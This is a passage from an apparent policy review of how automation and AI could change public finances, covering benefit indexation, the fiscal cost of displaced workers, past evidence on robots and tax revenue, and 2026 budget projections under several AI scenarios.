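The model's main results assume that cash benefits grow as fast as the economy. Many do not, because governments index them, raising them each year in line with prices or wages. Bastani and colleagues apply such rules to all cash benefits in the EU, which cost 17.6 percent of value added in 2023. In the benchmark scenario, that share falls by about 2.0 points if benefits follow prices and by 1.5 points if they follow wages. Either saving exceeds the 0.87-point rise in the deficit, so the overall budget would improve even if services kept up with demand.

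This improvement comes from pensions and other benefits growing more slowly than the economy. After inflation, a pension of €1,500 a month would stay at €1,500 under price indexation and rise to about €1,540 under wage indexation, while the economy grew by more than 12 percent. Wage indexation keeps pensioners' incomes in line with workers', but both fall behind those of capital owners. Actual spending would also depend on the number of recipients and on how governments set new pensions.

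US Social Security ties people's initial benefits to wage growth, then raises their payments only with prices after they retire. An AI boom that raised wages would therefore help future retirees but not current ones, and total spending on the program would grow more slowly than GDP, as Dynan and colleagues explain. Medicare pays for care instead of sending people a fixed sum, and official projections show its cost per person rising faster than GDP per person in the long run. Programs for people on low incomes cost less if growth lifts people out of poverty, but not if the gains go only to the rich.

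### What displaced workers cost

Bastani and colleagues assume in their model that everyone has a job. When machines take over a task, the workers move to other tasks at the going wage, so the government pays no additional unemployment benefits. They also set the pace of automation in advance, so taxes cannot change it. They think their results probably understate the pressure on budgets because automation may reduce employment.

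The omission could be large. Paying 1 percent of EU workers a benefit worth half of average labor costs would cost about 0.26 percent of value added. If a little over 3 percent of workers received it, the cost would equal the rise in the deficit in the benchmark scenario, before counting any lost tax revenue.

How much a government pays depends on its rules. US unemployment insurance generally replaces about half of the former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. For the $50,000 job in the earlier examples, that is at most $12,500. The federal government also loses about $6,300 in income and payroll tax over the same half year, so the public cost is about $18,800. When the benefit runs out, this cost falls by two-thirds, whether or not the person has found work.

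Time limits on unemployment benefits save money, but they may be too short for people in shrinking occupations, who may have to retrain before anyone will hire them. Dynan and colleagues also note that the US system leaves out some groups, such as many gig workers, and pays nothing to someone who takes a new job at lower pay. A federal program for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade used to pay those aged 50 and over half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, but Congress let it lapse, and it is closed to anyone who lost a job after June 2022. The usual objection to longer or more generous benefits is that people put off looking for work, and studies do find that people search harder when their benefits are about to end. But other research finds that benefits should be more generous when jobs are scarce.

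Americans often lose their health insurance along with their job. If many people lost coverage at once, the government would face pressure to expand public insurance. A laid-off worker in Britain keeps the same access to the National Health Service, so the cost there is mainly lost tax revenue.

A long spell without work also lowers a person's later pension, because US Social Security bases benefits on past earnings. The pension fund loses contributions immediately but doesn't save money from smaller pensions until years or decades later. The government may then spend some of those savings on other benefits for poor retirees.

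### How much workers lose after a layoff

Many displaced workers find new jobs, which is the main objection to treating automation as a lasting burden on the state. ITIF's *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026) criticizes economists for writing as if a layoff ended someone's career, and cites official figures in which about 66 percent of workers who had lost a job of at least three years were working again. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) has the newest figure, which is about the same. Of the 3.3 million people who lost such jobs between 2023 and 2025, whether or not automation was the cause, 66.1 percent had jobs in January 2026.

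About a third of long-tenured displaced workers did not have jobs in January 2026. About 17 percent of the displaced men and 14 percent of the displaced women had left the labor force, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026), so roughly 18 percent of all the displaced workers were still looking. Distribution Strategy Group's *Manufacturing Worker Displacement Jumps, Raising Demand Questions for Distributors* reports that only about 49 percent of people who went from one full-time job to another earned at least as much as before, down from about 62 percent two years earlier. Lower pay reduces tax revenue for as long as it lasts.

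Technology seems to make these losses worse. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*, reports that two Goldman Sachs economists followed more than 20,000 Americans. Over the ten years after a layoff, the earnings of people from occupations that technology was shrinking grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as the others. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (2023), Braxton and Taska attribute 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. New jobs in a person's old occupation demand new skills, and people who lack them move to occupations that pay less.

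Dutch evidence looks milder. In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020) used company accounts to find years in which a firm's spending on automation was at least three times its usual share of costs. They compared people who had worked at these firms for at least three years with similar workers at firms that automated five or more years later. Over five years, workers at the automating firms lost an average of 10 percent of one year's earnings, or about €4,000. In the published version, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025) estimated the loss at 9 percent. The loss came from more days without work, and daily pay hardly changed for people who had jobs.

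Benefits made up about €600 of the €4,000. At the EU's average tax rate on labor, the government would have lost roughly €1,500 in tax, more than twice what it paid out. Some of the cost also fell on pensions, because early retirement was 18 percent more common than among the comparison workers, though still rare at about 2 percent.

These averages include the many people who kept their jobs, which helps explain why they are smaller than the American figures. Studies of mass layoffs in the Netherlands do find lasting cuts in pay. Hanushek et al. (2025) found that large losses after firm closures fall on relatively few workers, while many others see little disruption or even earn more than expected. In a study of Dutch firms between 2009 and 2020, Acemoglu et al. (2025) found that robots reduced the earnings and employment of workers whose tasks they could do, while other workers gained. Taxes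 on those gains would cover part of the public cost.

How much workers lose after a layoff also differs by country. Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2023) found in *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* that earnings fell three times as much in Italy, Spain and Portugal as in Denmark and Sweden, mainly because fewer people in southern Europe found new work. Five years after a layoff, about 20 percent of laid-off workers in southern Europe had no job, compared with 5 percent in Sweden and Denmark, according to *Active labour market policies reduce earnings declines following job loss* from VATT, a Finnish research institute. VATT attributes part of the difference to programs such as training and job-search help.

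The United States spends less than a fifth of the advanced-economy average on such programs, relative to GDP. The programs have a mixed record in the United States, but Dynan and colleagues cite evidence that those that screen applicants and train them for industries in which local employers are hiring produce large and lasting gains in earnings.

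## What past automation did to public revenue

The Dutch government lost about €1,500 in tax over five years for each worker whose firm automated. The effect on a whole country's revenue also depends on what happened to everyone else, including the firms' owners, customers and other staff. Europe and the United States have good statistics on two earlier waves of automation, industrial robots and computers, but few economists have measured how either affected public revenue. Most of the research covers factory robots, so it is weaker evidence about software that does office work.

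### Robots and computers in Europe

In the broadest study, *Automation and taxation* (2024), Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis compared 19 European countries from 1995 to 2016. They measured each country's industrial robots per hour worked and, separately, its stock of information and communication technology (ICT), meaning computers, communications equipment and software, per hour worked. They then tested whether tax revenue was lower when a country had more of either. They controlled for permanent differences between countries, shocks common to all of them in a given year, GDP growth, public debt and several other influences. Because the 2008 financial crisis disrupted tax revenue across Europe, they allowed the effects to differ before and after it.

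The table converts their estimates to percentages. Each figure is the difference in revenue associated with one standard deviation more robots or ICT. A standard deviation measures the typical spread among the countries and years in the data.

| Difference in revenue (percent) | Robots, 1995–2007 | Robots, 2008–2016 | ICT, 1995–2007 | ICT, 2008–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All taxes | −6.5 | +0.2 | −4.0 | −3.0 |
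| Social contributions and payroll taxes | −8.2 | +1.2 | −12.6 | +3.5 |
| Taxes on income, profits and property | −10.7 | +0.8 | −11.0 | −4.4 |
| Taxes on goods and services | −2.7 | −1.4 | −3.4 | −7.2 |

There is strong evidence that robots reduced total revenue, and revenue from taxes on income, profits and property, before 2008. The other robot figures for that period could be due to chance. The evidence for ICT is weak in both periods, and its effect on total revenue loses statistical significance when Hötte and colleagues measure revenue as a share of GDP. After 2007 the estimated robot effect disappears, but the margin of error is about 3 percent in either direction, so a loss of 1 or 2 percent is still possible.

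Hötte and colleagues call all these effects small and write that, before 2008, an increase of one standard deviation in robots was associated with 0.07 percent less revenue. That figure seems to be a mistake. They measure revenue in logarithms, so their estimate of −0.069 means a drop of nearly 7 percent, which is large.

The tax estimates are also incomplete because they hold wages, capital income and output constant. If robots lower wages and tax revenue falls as a result, the table leaves out most of that loss. Hötte and colleagues estimate the effect on income separately. Before 2008, an increase of one standard deviation in robots was associated with about 24 percent less labor income and 20 percent less capital income. In their data, 1 percent less labor income is associated with 0.46 percent less tax, so the fall in labor income would have reduced revenue by roughly another 12 percent.

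Robots alone are very unlikely to have had effects that large. A more likely explanation is that countries with many robots, such as Germany, grew slowly in those years while countries with few, such as Latvia and Lithuania, were catching up from a low starting point. Adjusting for GDP growth may not fully remove this difference.

The split between types of tax is also misleading. The published paper classifies the tax that robots reduced before 2008 as tax on capital. But the appendix to the 2022 version, by Hötte and colleagues, shows that this category contains all taxes on income, including income tax on wages. The labor category contains only social contributions and payroll taxes. By this definition, Danish workers pay almost no tax on their labor, because Denmark funds its welfare state through income tax. The drop in "capital" taxes may therefore be partly or mostly a drop in workers'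 income tax, so it doesn't show that taxes on profits fell.

Hötte and colleagues warn against treating any of their results as causal. Firms buy more machines when business is good, so the economy may drive automation as well as the other way round. The researchers tried to get around this by using other countries' imports of robots and ICT to predict how much of each a country would adopt, but the predictions were too weak to be useful. They also replaced each year's robots and ICT with the following year's, which should not be able to affect taxes already paid. Some of the estimates held up anyway, which counts against a causal reading, but robot numbers change so slowly that neighboring years look almost the same, so the check is inconclusive. When they left Germany out, the early drop in taxes on income, profits and property was no longer statistically significant.

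They conclude that worries about the tax base are short-sighted if they rest on the early years of a technology, and that lost revenue does not justify a robot tax, a tax on machines that replace workers. They think new jobs and higher output later made up for the early losses. Their results for individual industries partly support this. In industries that use robots, one standard deviation more robots went with about 4 percent less employment after 2007, but total pay did not clearly fall. The financial crisis may also explain the change, since it began just as the robot effect ended.

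### Local budgets in the United States

Economists can also compare places within one country, which share the same national tax laws and recessions. Acemoglu and Restrepo (*Robots and Jobs*, 2020) used differences in industry between US areas to estimate how robots affected employment and wages from 1990 to 2007. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent.

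Spreen, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Industrial automation and local public goods*, found that US state and local governments with more exposure to automation had significant declines in revenue and spending per resident. They cut mostly school spending, mainly because states gave less money to school districts. Students' test scores fell as well. An automated factory could therefore reduce the budget of a school elsewhere in the state, because the state spreads the loss across school districts.

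Import competition from China is a useful comparison for automation because it also took away factory jobs quickly and in particular places. Feler and Senses (2017), in *Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods*, found that house prices and business activity fell in the areas that faced the most competition, relative to other areas. Local governments there rely heavily on property and sales taxes, so they collected less and provided fewer services. These losses came when people needed public services most, according to a summary of the research by IZA, a labor economics institute in Germany. Feler and Senses also found that state and federal governments had little ability to make up for the losses. Wang, Spreen and Yang (2022), in *A Replication of "Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods"*, repeated the analysis with data built in different ways and got generally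 similar results.

These studies compare places with each other, so they can't show whether the whole country collected less tax. Suppose a car factory in Ohio replaces 500 workers with robots. Ohio loses income tax and sales tax, and the town may collect less property tax if house prices fall. But the factory's owners may live in other states and pay tax there on some of the extra profit, and drivers everywhere may pay a little less for cars and spend the savings on something else. Some of the revenue Ohio loses then reappears in other budgets, which helps explain how local governments could lose revenue even if automation had little effect on national revenue.

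Results from elsewhere also differ. A London School of Economics blog article describes research on Japan, where areas with more robots had a lower share of people in work. The writer thinks this may be partly because the population grew, and that robots may have helped pay for more attractive places to live. They also warn against expecting the same effects on local taxes and spending in other countries. According to the article, Acemoglu and Restrepo found no loss of local employment from investment in information technology in the United States.

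AI also brings new income to some places. Alvarez and Argente (2026) studied areas where data centers expanded and found that employment, wages and the income people reported on their tax returns rose. House and electricity prices rose too. The effect on companies' total payroll was less certain. Data centers can be built wherever there is land and power, so the areas that gain this revenue may not be the ones where AI replaces workers.

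### Social insurance

Robots can also change what governments spend on social insurance. US Social Security Disability Insurance pays people who can no longer work because of their health, and most recipients also get Medicare after a waiting period. Robots might increase claims by replacing workers in poor health, who then have few other job options. They might also reduce claims by taking over the heavy lifting that injures workers.

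In *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance*, Altindag, Taha and colleagues (2026) tested this with confidential records of applications from 2004 to 2016. They predicted where robots would arrive by combining each US area's mix of industries in 1970 with the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe between 1994 and 2004. A local health problem or factory closure in America can't have caused that pattern, so the method helps separate the effect of robots from other local changes.

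Each additional robot per thousand workers lowered applications for disability benefits by about 8 per 100,000 working-age residents, with the largest drop among people aged 55 to 64. Nationally, this means about 35,000 fewer applications a year, which would save the government $3.4 billion in disability and Medicare payments, or about $17,000 per robot per year. The $3.4 billion is today's value of payments spread over many years, so the saving in any one year's budget is much smaller.

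By a rough calculation, the saving from fewer disability applications would cover less than a quarter of the lost payroll tax. In an area with 100,000 working-age adults, 60,000 of whom have jobs paying $50,000 a year, Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates imply that one more robot per thousand workers would eliminate 200 jobs and lower the pay of the remaining workers by $210 a year. Total pay would fall by about $22.6 million a year, and payroll tax, counting both the employer's and the worker's halves, would fall by about $3.5 million. Eight fewer disability applications would save around $0.8 million. The government would also lose income tax.

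But the two estimates cover different periods, and employment responded differently in each. Altindag and colleagues found that robots reduced employment early in their period and raised it later. Over the full period, 2004 to 2016, employment did not fall in the areas with more robots, and it rose among people aged 55 to 64, so those areas may have lost little or no payroll tax. Hötte and colleagues found a similar change in Europe with a different method. Robots may have caused only temporary job losses, or the recession and recovery may have produced the same pattern on both continents.

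Car and car-parts makers bought 81 percent of the new US robots in this period, so in practice Altindag and colleagues are comparing car-making areas with the rest of the country. Their result survives several checks for other changes in the car industry, but they acknowledge that having so many of the robots in one industry makes it harder to know how precise the estimate is. They also cite studies finding that robots reduced workers' compensation claims in South Korea but increased sick leave in Norwegian factories. Replacing accountants with AI would prevent few physical injuries, so the saving from fewer injuries probably applies much less to office work.

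China has installed robots quickly and pays for its pensions and health insurance partly through contributions from wages. Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2024), in *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, followed Chinese households over time and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots lowered employment by 7 percent and hourly earnings by 8 percent. Those are large losses of the income on which contributions depend. The study did not measure how much the insurance funds lost, which also depends on how many of the workers had been paying contributions.

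Zheng Gongcheng, president of the China Association of Social Security, says in *Experts warn of social security challenges in age of automation* (Chen, 2025) that the social security contribution base shrinks as robots replace workers. Zheng considers it plausible that machines will take 70 percent of manufacturing jobs. This warning is about the future, and it leaves out any contributions the replaced workers pay in their next jobs.

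### Has the labor share moved too slowly to matter?

A common objection is that automation lowers the labor share too slowly, if at all, to harm public revenue. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) makes this case starting from US tax revenue of about $4.7 trillion and a labor share of 57 percent, the figure for 2023. If the economy grows at its usual rate and the labor share stays the same, revenue rises to about $4.9 trillion the next year. For revenue to fall below $4.7 trillion instead, the labor share would have to drop to about 52 percent in a single year. To keep revenue below that level for ten years, the labor share would have to drop to roughly 21 percent. Over the past 73 years, it has fallen by an average of 0.1 percentage points a year.

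ITIF assumes that labor income is taxed at 17 percent, so each percentage point drop in the labor share reduces revenue by about $49 billion. Growth adds about $200 billion in a year, so the labor share would have to fall by between four and five points to cancel that gain.

ITIF's arithmetic is correct, but its test is too lenient because it asks when revenue would fall in dollars, and the growth it assumes includes inflation. If prices rise by 2.5 percent a year, a drop of a little under two points in the labor share is enough to reduce what the government can buy with its revenue. In ITIF's own model, a fall from 57 to 52 percent would leave the government with about $245 billion a year less than it would have with a stable labor share, or 5 percent of its revenue, even though growth would keep total revenue rising.

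ITIF overstates the loss by assuming that income shifted from workers to owners is not taxed, when companies and shareholders do pay some tax on it. But its 17 percent tax rate on labor is well below other estimates, and the two errors roughly cancel out. Its estimated loss of $245 billion is about 0.85 percent of GDP. That is within the range of 0.5 to 1 percent of national income implied by the tax rates of Dynan and colleagues and of Acemoglu and colleagues for a five-point fall in labor's share.

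The labor share in 2023 was also at the bottom of the 57 to 64 percent range that ITIF calls relatively stable. A fall of 0.1 points a year for 73 years adds up to about 7 points, the full width of that range. At the gaps between labor and capital tax rates given earlier, a 7-point fall would cost the US government 0.8 to 1.4 percent of national income a year. That is sizable next to a deficit of 6 percent of GDP, but it built up over seven decades, which gave Congress plenty of time to change tax rates.

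The trend also depends on how it is measured. Muresianu's *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, published by the Tax Foundation, leaves out depreciation and taxes on production, and finds that workers' share of the remaining income has been around 70 percent since 1940. This measure is a better guide to how income is divided, but tax revenue can fall relative to GDP even if that share stays at 70 percent. Computers and software wear out or go out of date quickly, so a growing share of GDP may go into replacing them, and companies deduct that spending.

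The objection is right about the past. The labor share has fallen slowly enough for governments to adjust, and rich countries on average now raise more tax relative to GDP than ever. Whether the objection holds for AI depends mainly on speed. ITIF expects displaced workers to move into new occupations, as they did after earlier waves of automation. There is some support for this in the fact that roughly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers had jobs again in January 2026. But if the labor share fell two percentage points in one year, that would be about twenty times the historical average, and Congress would have far less time to respond.

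### Jobs and tax receipts in 2025 and 2026

Any effect of AI on revenue would have to start with jobs or pay. In early 2026, Muresianu saw no evidence of large-scale disruption. US unemployment was 4.4 percent, and 83.7 percent of people aged 25 to 54 had a job or were looking for one, so the labor market was stronger than in most of the 2010s. Hiring for entry-level office jobs had slowed, but Muresianu thinks the case that AI was the main cause is weak. He also cites the Yale Budget Lab, which found that changes in the mix of occupations were similar to those after personal computers arrived.

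Federal tax receipts show no obvious damage either. If individual income and social insurance taxes kept their 85 percent share of receipts through all of fiscal 2026, they raised roughly $4.6 trillion, about 4 percent more than the year before. Because the published totals are rounded, the true increase could be about 3 to 6 percent, and some of it is inflation.

A moderate AI effect could easily go unnoticed in these totals, though. RAND estimates that taxes on labor make up about 65 percent of federal revenue, which implies that they raise around $3.4 trillion a year. If AI had removed 1 percent of all pay, equivalent to about 1.6 million average jobs, the government would have lost about $34 billion. Ordinary pay rises would have made up for that loss, which is less than a fifth of the rise in income and payroll taxes between the two years.

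Other changes in receipts can be just as large. Individual income tax receipts rise and fall with the stock market because they include tax on capital gains. Employers also withhold tax when they pay staff in shares, so an AI boom can raise the tax withheld at technology companies while other firms cut jobs. The Treasury first estimates how much of the withheld money is income tax and how much is payroll tax, then corrects the split later, so the correction may hide a small dip in payroll tax alone. A loss of 1.6 million jobs would be easier to see in the unemployment rate, which would rise by about one percentage point if everyone who lost a job kept looking for work.

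## What projections say about AI and public budgets

A moderate effect of AI would be hard to see in today's tax receipts, so economists use scenarios, in which they assume that AI changes jobs, profits or growth in a particular way and calculate the effect on the budget under existing laws. Four groups published such scenarios in 2026, and they disagree about whether AI would help or hurt public budgets. Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner calculate that faster growth would leave the US government with far less debt than official forecasts show. The Yale Budget Lab projects somewhat higher federal revenue. RAND's results range from a modest gain to a loss of nearly a tenth of federal revenue. The Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that works on sharing the gains from AI, finds that revenue in an average OECD country would stay roughly flat at best.

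### The official forecast

Dynan and colleagues and the Yale Budget Lab both use a forecast by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) as their baseline. CBO assumes that current laws will stay in place and projects that federal debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056.

CBO's forecast already includes a contribution from AI, which it expects to add 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade to the growth of total factor productivity (the output that businesses get from a given amount of labor and capital). That adds up to about 1 percent, slightly more than Daron Acemoglu's estimate of at most 0.66 percent over ten years. Freedom Bunker's *Robo-cession* (2026), a commentary on RAND's work, cites Acemoglu's estimate as a reason to doubt predictions of mass unemployment. But he made it in 2024, when AI could do far fewer tasks.

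The forecast also changes a lot from year to year. In 2025, before that year's tax cuts, CBO projected debt of 156 percent of GDP by 2055, according to The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025). CBO published eight alternative projections as well. If productivity grew half a point faster each year, debt would reach only 113 percent. If interest rates rose by an extra 0.05 points each year, it would pass 200 percent.

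A standard formula shows why growth and interest rates matter so much:

*next year's debt = this year's debt × (1 + interest rate) ÷ (1 + growth rate) + primary deficit*

Debt and the deficit are measured here as shares of GDP. With debt at 101 percent, an extra half point of growth lowers the debt ratio by about half a point in a year. If the interest rate on all the debt rises by half a point, the gain disappears. CBO expects faster productivity growth to raise interest rates by roughly the same amount, so most of any lasting improvement has to come from a smaller primary deficit.

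### Where the debt reduction comes from

Dynan and colleagues add four versions of AI to the CBO forecast. They present them as illustrations and don't attach probabilities to them.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth (points a year) | Fewer workers | Who gets the extra income | GDP after 30 years, against forecast | Debt after 30 years (percent of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO forecast | – | – | – | – | 175 |
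| Shared growth | 0.5 | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | +16 percent | 136 |
| Unequal growth | 0.5 | None | Richest fifth of households | +16 percent | 126 |
| Job losses | 0.5 | 2 percent | Richest fifth of households | +16 percent | About 126 |
| Gains to capital | 1.0 | 6 percent | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | +35 percent | 126 |

With shared growth, debt ends up 39 points below the forecast but still far higher than today. Only 2 of the 39 points come from revenue. Higher incomes push some people into higher tax brackets, because the brackets rise with inflation, not growth, but after three decades this brings in just 0.14 percent of GDP a year. Another 7 points come from the existing debt shrinking relative to a larger economy, after allowing for higher interest costs. If interest rates didn't rise, debt would be a further 12 points lower.

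The other 30 points come from spending that grows more slowly than GDP. Some of this slower growth is required by law, since Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise only with prices. Some also comes from CBO's method. In its faster-growth scenarios, CBO leaves Medicare spending unchanged for the first ten years, even though the economy is about 5 percent larger by the end of that decade. It also lets defense, transport, research and other programs that Congress funds each year shrink relative to the economy. Dynan and colleagues thought this went too far and let funding for these programs grow faster after the first decade, but it still falls from 6.1 percent of GDP in 2025 to 4.5 percent in 2056.

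Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may be "at least partly illusory". Congress has kept total revenue, and spending outside Social Security and the big health programs, roughly stable relative to GDP for decades. If it also let all spending grow with the larger economy, only about 9 of the 39 points of improvement would remain, and debt would still reach roughly 166 percent of GDP. The News reports that Kent Smetters, who runs a budget model at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AI to have a tiny effect on US debt within a decade, partly because Social Security claims follow average wages. This can be consistent with the 30-year result because the savings from price-linked pensions build up slowly.

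If all the extra income goes to the richest fifth of households, debt falls by another 10 points, because the government taxes their income at a higher average rate. Spending on health insurance for poor people and children falls less than with shared growth, since poorer households gain nothing, but the extra tax revenue more than makes up for this.

The debt figure for the job-loss scenario doesn't reflect what job losses would cost. In this scenario, about 3 million people who would otherwise have jobs are out of work at any one time, compared with the 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs that the United States lost to Chinese competition between 2000 and 2007. But Dynan and colleagues assume that the remaining workers make up all the lost output, for example by working longer hours or becoming more skilled, and they leave out the additional benefits that people without work would receive.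 Projected debt is therefore the same as if nobody had lost a job.

### Faster growth, lighter taxes

When the gains go to capital, the economy grows much faster than in the unequal-growth scenario, but debt falls by the same 49 points because the additional income is taxed at a lower rate. Dynan and colleagues apply a rate of 15 percent when all of that income goes to capital, and 25.9 percent when it goes to both the wages and the investments of rich households. At 25.9 percent, the faster growth would have lowered debt by 94 points, to 81 percent of GDP, which is below today's level. By the thirtieth year, the lower rate costs the government nearly 3 percent of GDP a year.

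The loss could be even larger, because Dynan and colleagues do not count the tax lost when displaced workers' existing pay becomes profit. That tax would be substantial if AI mainly replaced high earners, as RAND expects.

The Yale Budget Lab gets a similar result for a single year. In its rapid-growth scenario, the economy grows by 3.3 percent a year, labor's share of income falls, and federal revenue in 2030 is up to $216 billion (3.3 percent) higher than CBO expects. John Iselin and Ryan Nunn, quoted by TaxProf Blog, estimate that the gain would be about twice as large if labor and capital kept their 2026 shares of income. With slow AI growth, revenue hardly changes. CBO expects a deficit of $2.2 trillion in 2030, according to Axios, so the rapid-growth gain would cover only about a tenth of it, and the doubled gain about a fifth.

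An earlier Yale projection, from May 2026, included what the government might spend on people who leave the labor force. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports that debt would reach 118 percent of GDP in 2035 without an AI boom, but stay at about 100 percent with faster productivity growth and no loss of workers. If many people stopped working, debt would rise to 108 percent if each received $5,500 a year, in line with current unemployment benefits, or, according to Axios, to 112 percent if each received $42,000, the average value of retirement benefits. Job losses and the more generous aid would together cancel about two-thirds of the improvement from faster growth.

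Giving the same $42,000 in aid to each of the 3 million people in Dynan and colleagues' job-loss scenario would cost about $126 billion a year, or 0.4 percent of GDP. Over three decades, that would add very roughly 10 percentage points of GDP to the debt, as much as the government gained from the richest households' higher tax rate.

*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) covers ten years and includes some costs that the other studies leave out. A once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the annual deficit from roughly 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent. But displaced workers would need support, more income would go to lightly taxed capital, and interest rates would rise. An arms race in AI might raise defense spending. If AI improved medicine, people would live longer and collect pensions for more years. This would add about 3 million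 people of retirement age by 2036, according to 鉅亨網's *AI減赤2.2兆美元？*, a Chinese-language news summary of the paper. Harris and colleagues conclude that these costs could cancel more than half of the deficit reduction.

Several of these calculations suggest that the government would lose about half, or somewhat more, of what it might hope to gain from AI-driven growth. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they model the same tax system and mostly use the same official forecast, and each group chose how far labor's share or employment would fall.

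### Losing a tenth of all jobs

RAND's researchers modeled what would happen to federal revenue if AI displaced 10 percent of workers. The result depends on whether those workers find comparable new jobs and on who gets the savings from AI. Suppliers could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the savings as profit, or sell AI at cost, so that customers get the savings through lower prices.

Freedom Bunker lists the change in total revenue for all four combinations from RAND's brief. In the brief, labor taxes fall by 1.5 points when AI is expensive and workers find no new jobs. Subtracting the change in business taxes from the change in total revenue gives the other changes in labor taxes.

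| Change in federal revenue (points of GDP) | Labor taxes | Business taxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly prices, new jobs | +0.2 | +0.8 | +1.0 |
| Monopoly prices, no new jobs | −1.5 | +0.2 | −1.3 |
| Low prices, new jobs | +1.6 | −0.9 | +0.7 |
| Low prices, no new jobs | +0.5 | −2.1 | −1.6 |
| *Existing law (percent of GDP)* | *14.0* | *2.8* | *16.8* |

In these projections, revenue rises or falls depending on whether people find work. The price of AI mainly affects which tax revenue the government loses. The worst result is a loss equal to 1.6 percent of GDP, or roughly half a trillion dollars a year in today's economy.

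The gains in the table probably describe the economy after it has adjusted. Price and Suresh warn that even if displaced workers look for new work and find similar pay, the shock to the budget would be equivalent to that of a recession. They also examine an economy in which AI replaces all human labor. If monopolists own the systems, most former wages become profit, and corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labor.

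RAND describes its four combinations as the extreme end points of possible outcomes. Recent American experience lies between them, since about two-thirds of long-tenured workers who lost their jobs were working again by January 2026. If two-thirds of the workers displaced by AI found comparable jobs, and revenue changed in proportion, total revenue would rise by about 0.2 points of GDP with monopoly prices and barely change with low prices. Actual revenue would be somewhat lower, because many people who find new jobs earn less than before.

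### How cheap AI could cause deflation

RAND projects the lowest government revenue in an economy where AI is cheap and displaced workers stay unemployed. If software can do an accountant's work at almost no cost, every accounting firm buys it and competition forces fees down. The accountants lose their wages, but neither their former employers nor the AI suppliers earn much more profit. The same thing happens with the work of managers and lawyers. The pay of all these workers is part of the cost of nearly everything, so prices fall across the economy, which economists call deflation.

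Labor taxes rise relative to GDP even though a tenth of workers have no jobs, which is odd. Freedom Bunker suggests that GDP has fallen further than labor taxes in dollars, which fits the arithmetic. If labor taxes fell by a tenth in dollars, GDP would have to shrink by about 13 percent for their share to rise from 14.0 to 14.5 percent. Total federal revenue would then fall by about 21 percent in dollars, although it falls by only 1.6 points as a share of GDP. The existing debt would stay the same in dollars, so it would rise from 101 to about 116 percent of GDP.

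Whether automation would cause deflation depends partly on the Federal Reserve, which aims for 2 percent inflation and would cut interest rates or buy bonds if prices started to fall. Automation could make accounting cheaper without lowering prices in general if customers spent their savings elsewhere. Deflation is more likely if the displaced workers have little to spend. Price and Suresh recommend supporting demand in that case, but cautiously, because borrowing to do it would add to the debt.

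If ITIF is right that displaced workers move into new occupations, neither of RAND's worst cases will happen. RAND's model can't show whether ITIF is right, because the researchers chose in advance whether workers found jobs.

### Countries that buy their AI abroad

American scenarios usually assume that the United States can tax the extra profits from AI, but most other countries buy their AI from foreign companies. In *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, written for the Windfall Trust, Ieong, Saputra and colleagues simulated an average OECD country under six scenarios. Total tax revenue over ten years stays roughly flat under the most favorable assumptions and falls by up to 15 percent under the least favorable. Including even relatively modest spending on support for displaced workers raises the loss to as much as 28 percent.

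The average OECD country raised 33.7 percent of GDP in tax in 2023, so losing 15 percent of that revenue would equal about 5 percent of GDP a year, three times RAND's worst result. Profits that accrue abroad explain part of the difference, and Ieong and colleagues also count untaxed gains that reach consumers as lower prices or free services. They do not offer their results as predictions, and readers can change the assumptions in an online simulator.

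Other work supports the emphasis on ownership. In the European model, the deficit rose by 2.9 points of value added when foreigners owned all the new capital and paid tax on it in their own countries. The International Monetary Fund brought 50 finance and technology experts to Washington for a two-day exercise on AI and the economy, according to The Insider's *МВФ провел симуляцию «ИИ-апокалипсиса»*, a Russian summary of a Bloomberg report. The experts judged that falling income tax revenue was the most realistic route to a crisis. In the scenario where a few technology companies controlled AI, the damage was greatest in countries that use AI services without producing them, which meant nearly all countries except the United States and China. This is expert judgment rather than an estimate, but it agrees with the simulations.

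The effect on public budgets also depends on each country's tax system. *The Economist* calculated what would happen to tax revenue if labor's share of income fell by ten percentage points. According to its article, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world’s fiscal crunch*, Italy would fare worst among the big countries, with a deficit that could more than double relative to GDP. France and Germany are close behind. Australia and South Korea, which tax capital relatively heavily, would lose little revenue. *The Economist* assumed that government spending grows as fast as GDP, so its estimates leave out the savings that make up most of the budget improvement in the United States under shared growth.

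### Why the results disagree

The table compares the assumptions. For the Yale Budget Lab, it uses the July projection.

| | RAND | Yale Budget Lab | Dynan and colleagues | Ieong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country and period | US, after a single shock | US, 2030 | US, next 30 years | Average OECD country, ten years |
| Growth | No growth path; prices fall if AI is cheap | 3.3 percent a year in the rapid case | GDP 16 or 35 percent above forecast after 30 years | AI raises productivity; six scenarios |
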